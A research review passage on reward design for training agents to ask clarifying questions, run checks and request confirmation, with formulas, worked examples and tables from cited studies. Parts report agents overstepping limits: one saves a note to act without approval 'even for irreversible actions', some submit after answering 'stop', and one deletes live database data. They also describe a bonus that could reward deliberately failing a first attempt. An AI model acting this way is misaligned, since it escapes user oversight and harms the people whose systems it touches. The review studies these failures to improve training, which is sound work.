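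In *SpeakRL*, Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2025) go further and leave task success out of the reward. A judge model rates each clarification question for qualities such as relevance and specificity, and a format reward gives full marks only to outputs that contain both reasoning and a question. Success on simulated booking tasks still rose from 25.6% to 46.2%, and the average conversation shortened from 8.1 turns to 5.8. Asking helped because the tasks often contained real ambiguities. But Acikgoz and colleagues acknowledge that nothing penalises unnecessary questions and that an agent could exploit this in other settings. Their training and test tasks also came from the same part of one dataset.

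A safer-looking design pays for questions only when the final answer is correct. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning While Asking*, give a correct answer a base score S and raise it if the model asked n questions:

$$R=S\left(1+\frac{N-n}{N-1}\,H\right).$$

N is the maximum number of turns, and H is a judge's rating of how helpful the questions were, from 0 to 1. The extra reward shrinks with each additional question, and wrong answers receive no reward. On ambiguous mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 9.7% to 32.7%, with an average of 1.8 interaction turns.

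Chen and colleagues expect the model to answer clear requests directly. Yet a correct answer earns S without a question and can earn up to 2S after one. Direct answers earn more only if the judge rates needless questions zero. A slightly generous judge would teach the model to ask one question every time, even when the request is clear.

In software engineering, *Asking What Matters* rewards a question only if it concerns information that predicts success and users can realistically answer it. The second condition would rule out many of the questions in the study by Bose and colleagues, where users mostly replied that they had no strong preference.

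### Charging for questions

If bonuses encourage needless asking, a charge for each question should discourage it, but the right charge depends on the user. A driver who can't read long answers may welcome a short question that would annoy someone at a desk. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, therefore state the charges in the prompt and train one model to respond to all of them. The reward is

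$$R=\text{accuracy}-\alpha\cdot(\text{number of questions})-\beta\cdot(\text{words in the final answer}).$$

The model can guess, ask, or give an answer for each likely meaning of the request. As in the two-file case, a question is worthwhile only if it raises expected accuracy by more than the penalty α. This penalty discourages needless questions, but it doesn't help an agent that asks too little because it uses replies badly.

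The training method avoids the lucky guesses that arise when each prompt has one fixed intent. Berant and colleagues run many conversations about each request, and the simulated user means different things in different runs. For each setting of α and β, they find the sequence of actions with the highest average reward across all the meanings, then pick good conversations with that sequence for the model to imitate.

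Berant and colleagues found that models didn't respond properly to the penalties when only given them in a prompt. The trained models did, and they also adjusted to values of α and β that hadn't appeared in training.

A trainer can also fix the number of questions, so that the agent only has to learn which ones to ask. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* does this with image descriptions. The trainer hides between 1 and 15 details and allows one question per hidden detail. It rewards the share of hidden details that appear in the agent's final description, rather than rewarding individual questions.

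Training raised the share recovered from 27.7% to 78.2%. Without any questions, the trained model recovered 13.6% and the original 14.8%, so the gain came from the conversation, not better guessing. An outcome reward was enough to teach good asking here, probably because the model had to ask and could copy each reply into the description.

Training the models on what to ask didn't teach them when to stop. When the researchers let them choose, with a limit of two questions per hidden detail, the models asked fewer questions than with the fixed number and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less. The reward had no penalty for questions, so stopping early gained nothing, but training had not included the decision of when to stop.

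The study then tested the assistant on 76 people who described a picture for it to recreate. With the trained model, they answered 2.81 questions per picture instead of 4.90 with the original, finished sooner, and got closer matches. But each question was about 21 words longer, and the conversation averaged 267 words instead of 195. A penalty per question would not reflect this extra length. The reward in Berant and colleagues counts the words in the final answer but not those in the questions, so a model could avoid penalties by packing several questions into one.

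### Which rewards change the best policy

Some bonuses provably leave the best policy as it was. Ng, Harada and Russell described them in 1999 under the name potential-based shaping. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, as a rough guide to how promising it is. Moving from s to s′ then earns the bonus

$$F=\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

where γ is the discount factor. Over a whole attempt, the intermediate potentials cancel. If the final state has a potential of zero, which *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes is essential in tasks that end, the discounted bonuses always add up to −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent did. Under the best policy, as *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) puts it in symbols,

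$$Q^{*}_{\text{shaped}}(s,a)=Q^{*}(s,a)-\Phi(s).$$

The shaping subtracts the same amount from the value of every action in a state, so the ranking stays the same. The cancellation doesn't depend on the policy being optimal, so the equation also holds for the current policy's step values. In the two-file case with a penalty of 0.1 for asking, asking is worth 0.05 less than guessing at u = 0.1, and no shaping of this kind changes that difference. The shaping can give credit earlier and reduce noise, but it can't make the agent prefer a question whose answer it doesn't yet know how to use.

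IGPO comes close to potential-based shaping. If Φ is the agent's probability of the right answer and there is no discounting, each turn before the last earns the change in Φ, as the formula requires. But the last turn earns only the outcome reward and doesn't subtract the potential built up so far. The agent therefore benefits twice from a reply, once when Φ rises and again when it answers correctly. In the two-file case, this lowers the break-even point from u = 0.2 to u = 0.1.

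The designs can be compared by how much better asking is than guessing when each question costs 0.1 and the rewards simply add up:

| Reward | Two files, u = 0.1 | Two files, u = 0.9 | Clear request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | −0.05 | +0.35 | −0.10 |
| With potential-based shaping | −0.05 | +0.35 | −0.10 |
| With IGPO's information gain | 0.00 | +0.80 | −0.10 |
| With CIGAsk's ambiguity bonus | +0.55 | +0.95 | −0.40 |
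| With Chen and colleagues' bonus, S = 1 and H = 1 | +0.50 | +1.30 | +0.90 |

CIGAsk's ambiguity bonus changes the best policy, so that even an agent that ignores every reply should ask about ambiguous requests. The agent gets the bonus only once per conversation, so further questions don't increase it. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) argues that, in general, a one-time bonus can change which attempts score best, but a bonus at every step is more dangerous because it can favour longer attempts. AskBench's rewards are repeated, while AREW only moves credit between steps.

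The guarantee also fails if the trainer doesn't pass later bonuses back to earlier actions. *CIGPO* credits each turn only with its own information gain, so if a later turn makes the agent less certain of the answer, the question that led to that turn isn't penalized. CIGAsk likewise applies each information reward only to the question that produced it.

*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) shows how to convert any bonus into a form that preserves the best policies, so an agent that has found a best policy can't exploit the bonus. Converting a question bonus this way would remove the lasting incentive to ask needless questions. The bonus would also stop helping an agent that makes little use of answers, unless it led the agent to practise using them before it had learned accurate values.

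A trainer could avoid this trade-off by phasing out the bonus, like a prover's, once the agent's own rollouts favour asking. InfoPO already weights information gain most when all attempts in a group earn the same outcome, and less as outcomes spread out. This suits a hard task where every attempt fails, but it works poorly in the two-file case. Guesses there succeed half the time, so outcomes vary as much as possible and the weight is lowest, even if the agent can barely use a reply.

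## Do verification steps and confirmation requests suffer in the same way?

When an agent tests its own code, the score that rollouts give the test depends on how the agent uses the result, just as the score for a question depends on how it uses the answer. Checking also carries a risk, because the agent may wrongly conclude that correct work is faulty and break it. Most agents can follow a "yes" or a "stop", so the score for a confirmation request depends mainly on whether the reward counts harm and whether the simulated user ever refuses.

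### What a check is worth

Let e be the chance that an agent's finished work contains an error, d the chance that a check detects the error, and f the chance that the agent then fixes it. Let h be the chance that checking correct work leads the agent to spoil it, and c the penalty for the check. Compared with submitting the work at once, checking gains

$$Q^{\pi}(\text{check})-Q^{\pi}(\text{submit})=e\,d\,f-(1-e)\,h-c.$$

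Suppose an agent's code is wrong 30% of the time. Its tests catch 90% of the errors, but it fixes only 20% of those caught. False alarms lead it to break 5% of its correct programs, and running the tests deducts 0.03 from its score. Testing therefore changes its expected score by 0.054 − 0.035 − 0.03 = −0.011, from 0.70 if it submits without testing to 0.689. If the agent fixed 80% of the errors caught, the same tests would raise its expected score by 0.151.

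The repair rate f affects the value of a check in the same way that the agent's use of the answer affects the value of a question. Better tests can't make up for a low f, since checking would still be worth −0.005 to this agent even if the tests caught every error. A check can also lose value as the agent's work improves. When only 5% of programs have errors, checking is worth −0.04 even if the agent fixes four in five of the errors it catches, because there are fewer faulty programs to repair and more correct ones to spoil.

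### Second attempts that changed nothing

Asking a model to check its work can substantially lower its accuracy. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had Gemini 1.5 Flash solve mathematics problems, then reread each solution and correct any error, without telling it whether its first answer was right. Before training, this check turned 4.6% of all answers from wrong to right and 15.8% from right to wrong. Rollouts would have correctly given the check a value of −0.112 for that model.

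Ordinary reinforcement learning over both attempts raised the accuracy of each but not the difference between them. The model learned not to change its first answer. Kumar and colleagues explain that, on the training problems, a model can get as much reward by getting the first answer right and keeping it as by learning to correct mistakes.

Their method, SCoRe, starts by training the second attempt while holding first attempts close to the original model's, so that there are still mistakes to correct. It then trains both attempts and adds a bonus to the reward for the second:

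$$b=\alpha\,(r_2-r_1),$$

where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one. Correcting a mistake earns α and spoiling a right answer loses α.

| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | −11.2 |
| First attempts only | 61.8% | 59.4% | −2.4 |
| SCoRe without the separate first stage | 59.2% | 61.4% | +2.2 |
| SCoRe without the bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% | +2.6 |
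| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | +4.4 |

The bonus could reward a model for deliberately getting its first attempt wrong. Two right answers earn a total of 2, while a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 1 + α, and Kumar and colleagues recommend an α above 1. Their model apparently didn't exploit this, since its first attempts were equally accurate with and without the bonus.

Most of the improvement came from the agent changing fewer correct answers to wrong ones. The share of answers changed this way on the second look fell from 15.8% to 1.4% after training, while the share corrected rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%. Because the second look was compulsory, the experiment shows how training changes an agent's use of a check, but not whether the agent would choose to check.

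### Tests that made repairs worse

Coding agents can run tests, which give better evidence than a second look. Tao, Peng and colleagues studied this in *ExecCritic* (2026), using SWE-bench Verified and never showing the agents its official tests. One agent writes a test from the issue description, and another writes the patch. The system submits the patch if it passes the test. Otherwise, the agent that wrote the patch sees the test output and can revise up to five times. Both agents start from the same 35-billion-parameter Qwen model.

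| Repairing agent | Source of the test | Issues resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Original | No test | 61.2% |
| Original | Original Qwen model | 57.3% |
| Original | GPT-5.6 | 65.3% |
| Trained | No test | 68.3% |
| Trained | Trained Qwen model | 72.6% |

The same repair agent lost 3.9 points with tests from one source and gained 4.1 with tests from another. The agent submits a passing patch unchanged, so a bad test can lower the result only if it fails a good patch and the agent then breaks that patch. Apart from chance differences between runs, these false alarms must explain the loss. A valid test should fail on the faulty code and pass on the reference fix, but only 22.2% of the original model's tests did both. With accurate rollouts, running these tests would have scored lower than submitting the patch, which would have been the right ranking for this agent.

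Training raised the share of valid tests to 62.2%. The reward for a test depended on whether it distinguished correct patches from incorrect ones, not on whether the repairing agent used it. A good test could therefore earn credit even when the repair failed, much as a good question earns credit under an information reward. Tao and colleagues note that the final system also uses more computation than the version without tests.

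How much a false alarm hurts depends on what the agent does next. If the agent throws the work away and samples a fresh attempt, a false alarm only wastes an attempt. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, prove this for a system that samples many solutions and submits one that a scorer accepts. If each solution is right with probability p, and the scorer accepts every right solution and a fraction α of the wrong ones, the success rate can't rise above

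$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,\alpha},$$

however many solutions it samples. With p = 0.5 and α = 0.4, the ceiling is 71%. A scorer that instead rejects some right solutions but no wrong ones has no such ceiling. For an agent that revises its work, however, false alarms can do lasting damage, as they did in *ExecCritic*.

In ordinary use, writing extra tests may make little difference either way. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) prompted four models to write more or fewer test files on the same benchmark. The number of issues solved changed by between 0 and 13 out of 500, which was not statistically significant, while the number of model calls or tokens changed substantially for three of the models. GPT-5.2 created test files in 2.4% of its attempts and solved 71.8% of the issues, while Kimi K2 Thinking created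 them in 97.6% and solved 63.4%. The agents often ignored the new prompt, which would hide some of any real effect. But if the true benefit is close to zero, even a small penalty for extra steps would mean that accurate rollouts give skipping the tests a higher estimated value than writing them.

### How step scorers treat checks and corrections

A trained scorer can undervalue a check even when the agent uses it well. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) gave process reward models two sets of math solutions that all reached the right answer. In the first set every step was correct, and in the second the solver made a mistake and then corrected it. The reward model from *Math-Shepherd* accepted 79% of the first set but only 27% of the second. One newer model accepted 98% of the first set and 88% of the second, and another accepted 93% and 59%.

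Yang and colleagues blame the training data, which usually leave out everything after the first mistake in a failed solution, so the scorer is trained on few recoveries. A search that relied on such scores would tend to discard solutions in which the agent had caught its own error. However, the test doesn't isolate the correcting step, because each verdict covers a whole solution, including the original mistake. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) still avoids the problem by restricting its main method to reasoning without backtracking, and it only sketches an extension.

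Rollout labels can also give a check too little credit by overrating the mistake before it. Suppose a solution contains an error that the agent finds and fixes in 30% of continuations. If it runs a check that exposes the error, it succeeds in 90%. The check should earn 0.6, the increase in the success rate. *Math-Shepherd*'s hard label gives a step full marks if at least one of eight continuations succeeds, so the faulty solution already gets full marks 94% of the time. The check then earns only about 0.06 on average.

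*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by using a language model to check whether each successful continuation revised the step under evaluation in order to succeed. If it did, it counts as a failure for that step. This filter brought labels closer to human judgments for all seven models that generated continuations, raising accuracy from 61.0% to 68.2% in one case. However, the filtered label measures whether a step is correct and no longer estimates the chance of success after it. A trainer who wants step values should therefore count successful corrections as successes and use the share of continuations that succeed instead of a binary label.

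Human labels can produce the same leniency. Agrawal and colleagues found that one widely used scorer identified 95% of correct steps but only 31% of incorrect ones. In the human-labelled dataset they examined, 73% of the steps are correct although only 14% of the full solutions are, so a scorer trained on it gets far more examples of correct steps than incorrect ones. If a lenient scorer gives a faulty solution 0.9 and the repaired one 0.95, the repair raises the score by only 0.05. Another scorer was stricter, identifying 52% of correct steps and 74% of incorrect ones.

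Some newer methods err in favour of checks. Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TrajEvolve*, find useless steps by deleting them from a successful attempt and replaying the remaining actions. This can't measure the value of looking inside a cupboard, because the recorded actions work just as well without the look, even though the agent might not have chosen them without it. Wen and colleagues therefore label every information-gathering step as necessary, so a pointless check gets the same credit as a vital one. By contrast, *Coverage, Not Targeting* (2026) points out that graders based only on changes in the environment can't directly score a step that changes nothing, which includes any check that only reads.

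Rollouts avoid both problems because the agent chooses its later actions again. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) applies them to short segments of successful attempts. A language model picks a segment that may have decided the outcome, and the trainer compares the success rates of continuations from just before and just after it. If the rate rises, the trainer adds credit. Otherwise, it leaves the usual GRPO advantage unchanged. A check with a low score therefore loses no credit, but noise can reward a useless one. With eight continuations on each side and a 50% success rate, a segment that changes nothing earns about 0.1 on average. The method beat GRPO by 7% to 10% on household, shopping and search tasks, but those gains don't show whether checks earned the extra credit.

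Training on outcomes can improve the abilities that make checks worthwhile. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) reports that models became better at judging their own final answers as they learned to solve problems, though they could become worse at judging the full reasoning. A model trained on multi-turn tool use was much better at judging reasoning than the other models trained on a single kind of task. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports the reverse effect, in which training a model only to verify its own answers made it better at solving problems. Zhu and colleagues' coding agent improved most in states just after an error. These results suggest that d and f can rise without a special reward for checking, but they concern how well a model checks or repairs, not how often it chooses to check.

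### A reply that is easy to use

Poor use of the reply matters much less with confirmation requests. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) answered agents' questions with a fixed "Yes, go ahead with that action." Agents that had asked a simple permission question carried out the action in 117 of 120 cases. They acted after only 75% of questions that mixed permission with a request for information, and 33% of questions about timing, because "yes" doesn't specify a time. Since the answer was always yes, the test doesn't show how reliably agents obey a refusal.

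The value of confirming comes almost entirely from refusals. Suppose a planned action is harmful with probability w. A harmless action earns 1, stopping earns 0, and harm costs L. Let n be the chance that the user refuses a harmful plan and the agent obeys, and g the chance that the agent then finds a plan that works. Confirming instead of acting at once gains

$$Q^{\pi}(\text{confirm})-Q^{\pi}(\text{act})=w\,n\,(L+g)-c.$$

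If w is 0.01, c is 0.1 and the user refuses every harmful plan, confirming is worthwhile only if L + g exceeds 10. A reward that counts only completed tasks sets L to 0, and g can't exceed 1, so even an ideal agent would learn not to confirm.

If the simulated user approves everything, n is 0 and each request loses c, whatever the value of L. Real users may not refuse often either. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic figure that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of permission prompts. A simulated user who approved at that rate would refuse nothing in 56% of sets of eight requests. If real users approve out of habit, confirmation prevents less harm than it seems to, which lowers its value even for an agent that always obeys.

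After training, an agent can also learn too much from one approval. In an example from *The Memory Trap* (2026), an agent asks before deleting a file that the user added that morning, and the user tells it to go ahead without asking. The agent then saves a note to act without approval in future, "even for irreversible actions", although the user had excused it from asking about only one minor chore.

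### Harm too rare for eight rollouts

Now suppose the reward does count harm, with L at 50, and the user refuses every harmful plan. With w still at 0.01 and c at 0.1, acting at once is worth 0.99 − 0.50 = 0.49 and confirming is worth 0.99 − 0.10 = 0.89. But the chance that eight rollouts of acting contain no harm is

$$0.99^{8}\approx 0.92.$$

So in 92% of comparisons, acting gets a perfect 1 and confirming gets at most 0.9. In the other 8%, acting scores far below zero. The estimates are unbiased, and over thousands of comparisons these rare, large losses would put confirming ahead by 0.4 on average.

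GRPO's division by the standard deviation upsets this balance. Suppose each group has eight attempts, of which four confirm and four act. When no plan in the group is harmful, each attempt that confirms gets an advantage of −1, although it earned only 0.1 less. When one of the acting attempts does harm, the division scales down the loss of 50 along with every other difference in reward, so the attempts that confirmed get only about +0.4. Averaged over all groups, confirming has an advantage of about −0.9, so training teaches the agent to stop confirming even though confirming earns more reward on average.

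If harm varies between rollouts and occurs in 1% of them, a trainer needs about 300 rollouts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. But harm often depends on something fixed in the saved state, such as whether a backup is the only copy, and every rollout from that state shares it. If one state in 100 is dangerous, rollouts from the other 99 will never show the harm, so the trainer needs more tasks rather than more rollouts per task. The trainer could also make dangerous tasks more common and reduce the penalty to match. Raising the share of tasks with harm from 1% to 20% and cutting the penalty from 50 to 2.5 keeps the expected loss from acting at 0.5, but the agent encounters harm 20 times as often.

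Real destructive actions can be rarer than 1 in 100. *InfraBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that maintain servers and databases, flagged three destructive file operations in the logs of 515 trials. One of them deleted live data from a database replica. At that rate, a set of eight trials would contain none about 95% of the time. The review of the logs was incomplete, so the true rate may be higher.

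### How often agents confirm, ask or guess

Ji and colleagues tested five combinations of a model and the software that runs it on routine operations, such as deleting old branches or rolling back a release. They wrote 2,208 instructions that varied in how clearly they stated the action and its target, and in how much damage a mistake could do. The agents had no built-in approval step, but they could still stop and ask.

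The agents asked in 1.7% to 44.5% of runs, depending on the combination. When an agent acted, it changed the wrong thing or went further than necessary in 55.8% to 67.8% of cases, or 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs. Agents acted almost as often when a mistake would affect shared or production systems (64.0% of runs) as when it would be contained (65.5%). A vague target made them ask more. Ji and colleagues suggest that an unclear target gives the agent a specific question to ask, while danger alone leaves no fact missing. The agents apparently asked to get information and seldom to get permission.

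Ji and colleagues also argue that rewards for completing tasks favour action over restraint. This fits the arithmetic above, but they tested finished agents, so their results can't separate the effect of the reward from other influences. The surrounding software is one such influence, since agents built on the same OpenAI model asked in 31.8% of runs under OpenAI's own Codex software and in 10.5% under an open alternative.

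Agents also ask for confirmation less often than their stated judgments suggest. Pochampally showed ten models a proposed action and asked whether to go ahead, ask permission, request information or refuse, then gave them the same scenarios as tasks to carry out with tools. All ten asked less often when acting, and for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The two settings differed in several ways, including whether the model saw the proposed action, so the cause is unclear. When a written rule specified whether to ask, the three models tested followed it at least 97% of the time. A developer who knows which actions need approval can therefore write a rule instead of relying on training.

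*SEAM* (2026) comes closest to directly testing a check before a risky action. The experiment rebuilt the exact state of computer-using agents just before they confirmed a final submission. Each agent then either continued directly or first answered whether to submit or stop. The question cut harmful submissions by 5 to 12 percentage points and lowered completion of harmless tasks by less than 3 points. It helped most when the warning sign was on the page in front of the agent, and hardly at all when the agent had read it several steps earlier. In one setting, agents that had answered "stop" submitted anyway in 14 of 66 cases.

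Whether such a check scores well depends on the reward. Suppose one task in 100 is harmful and asking the question lowers the completion rate on the others by 3 points. If asking also lowers the harm rate on harmful tasks by 5 points, it breaks even when the penalty for harm is about 59 times the reward for completing a task. If it lowers the harm rate by 12 points, it breaks even at about 25 times.

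The agents in *SEAM* were not being trained, and they questioned themselves instead of a user. No published experiment appears to repeat this comparison with a user who can refuse, or to track the rollout values of checks and confirmations separately while an agent learns.
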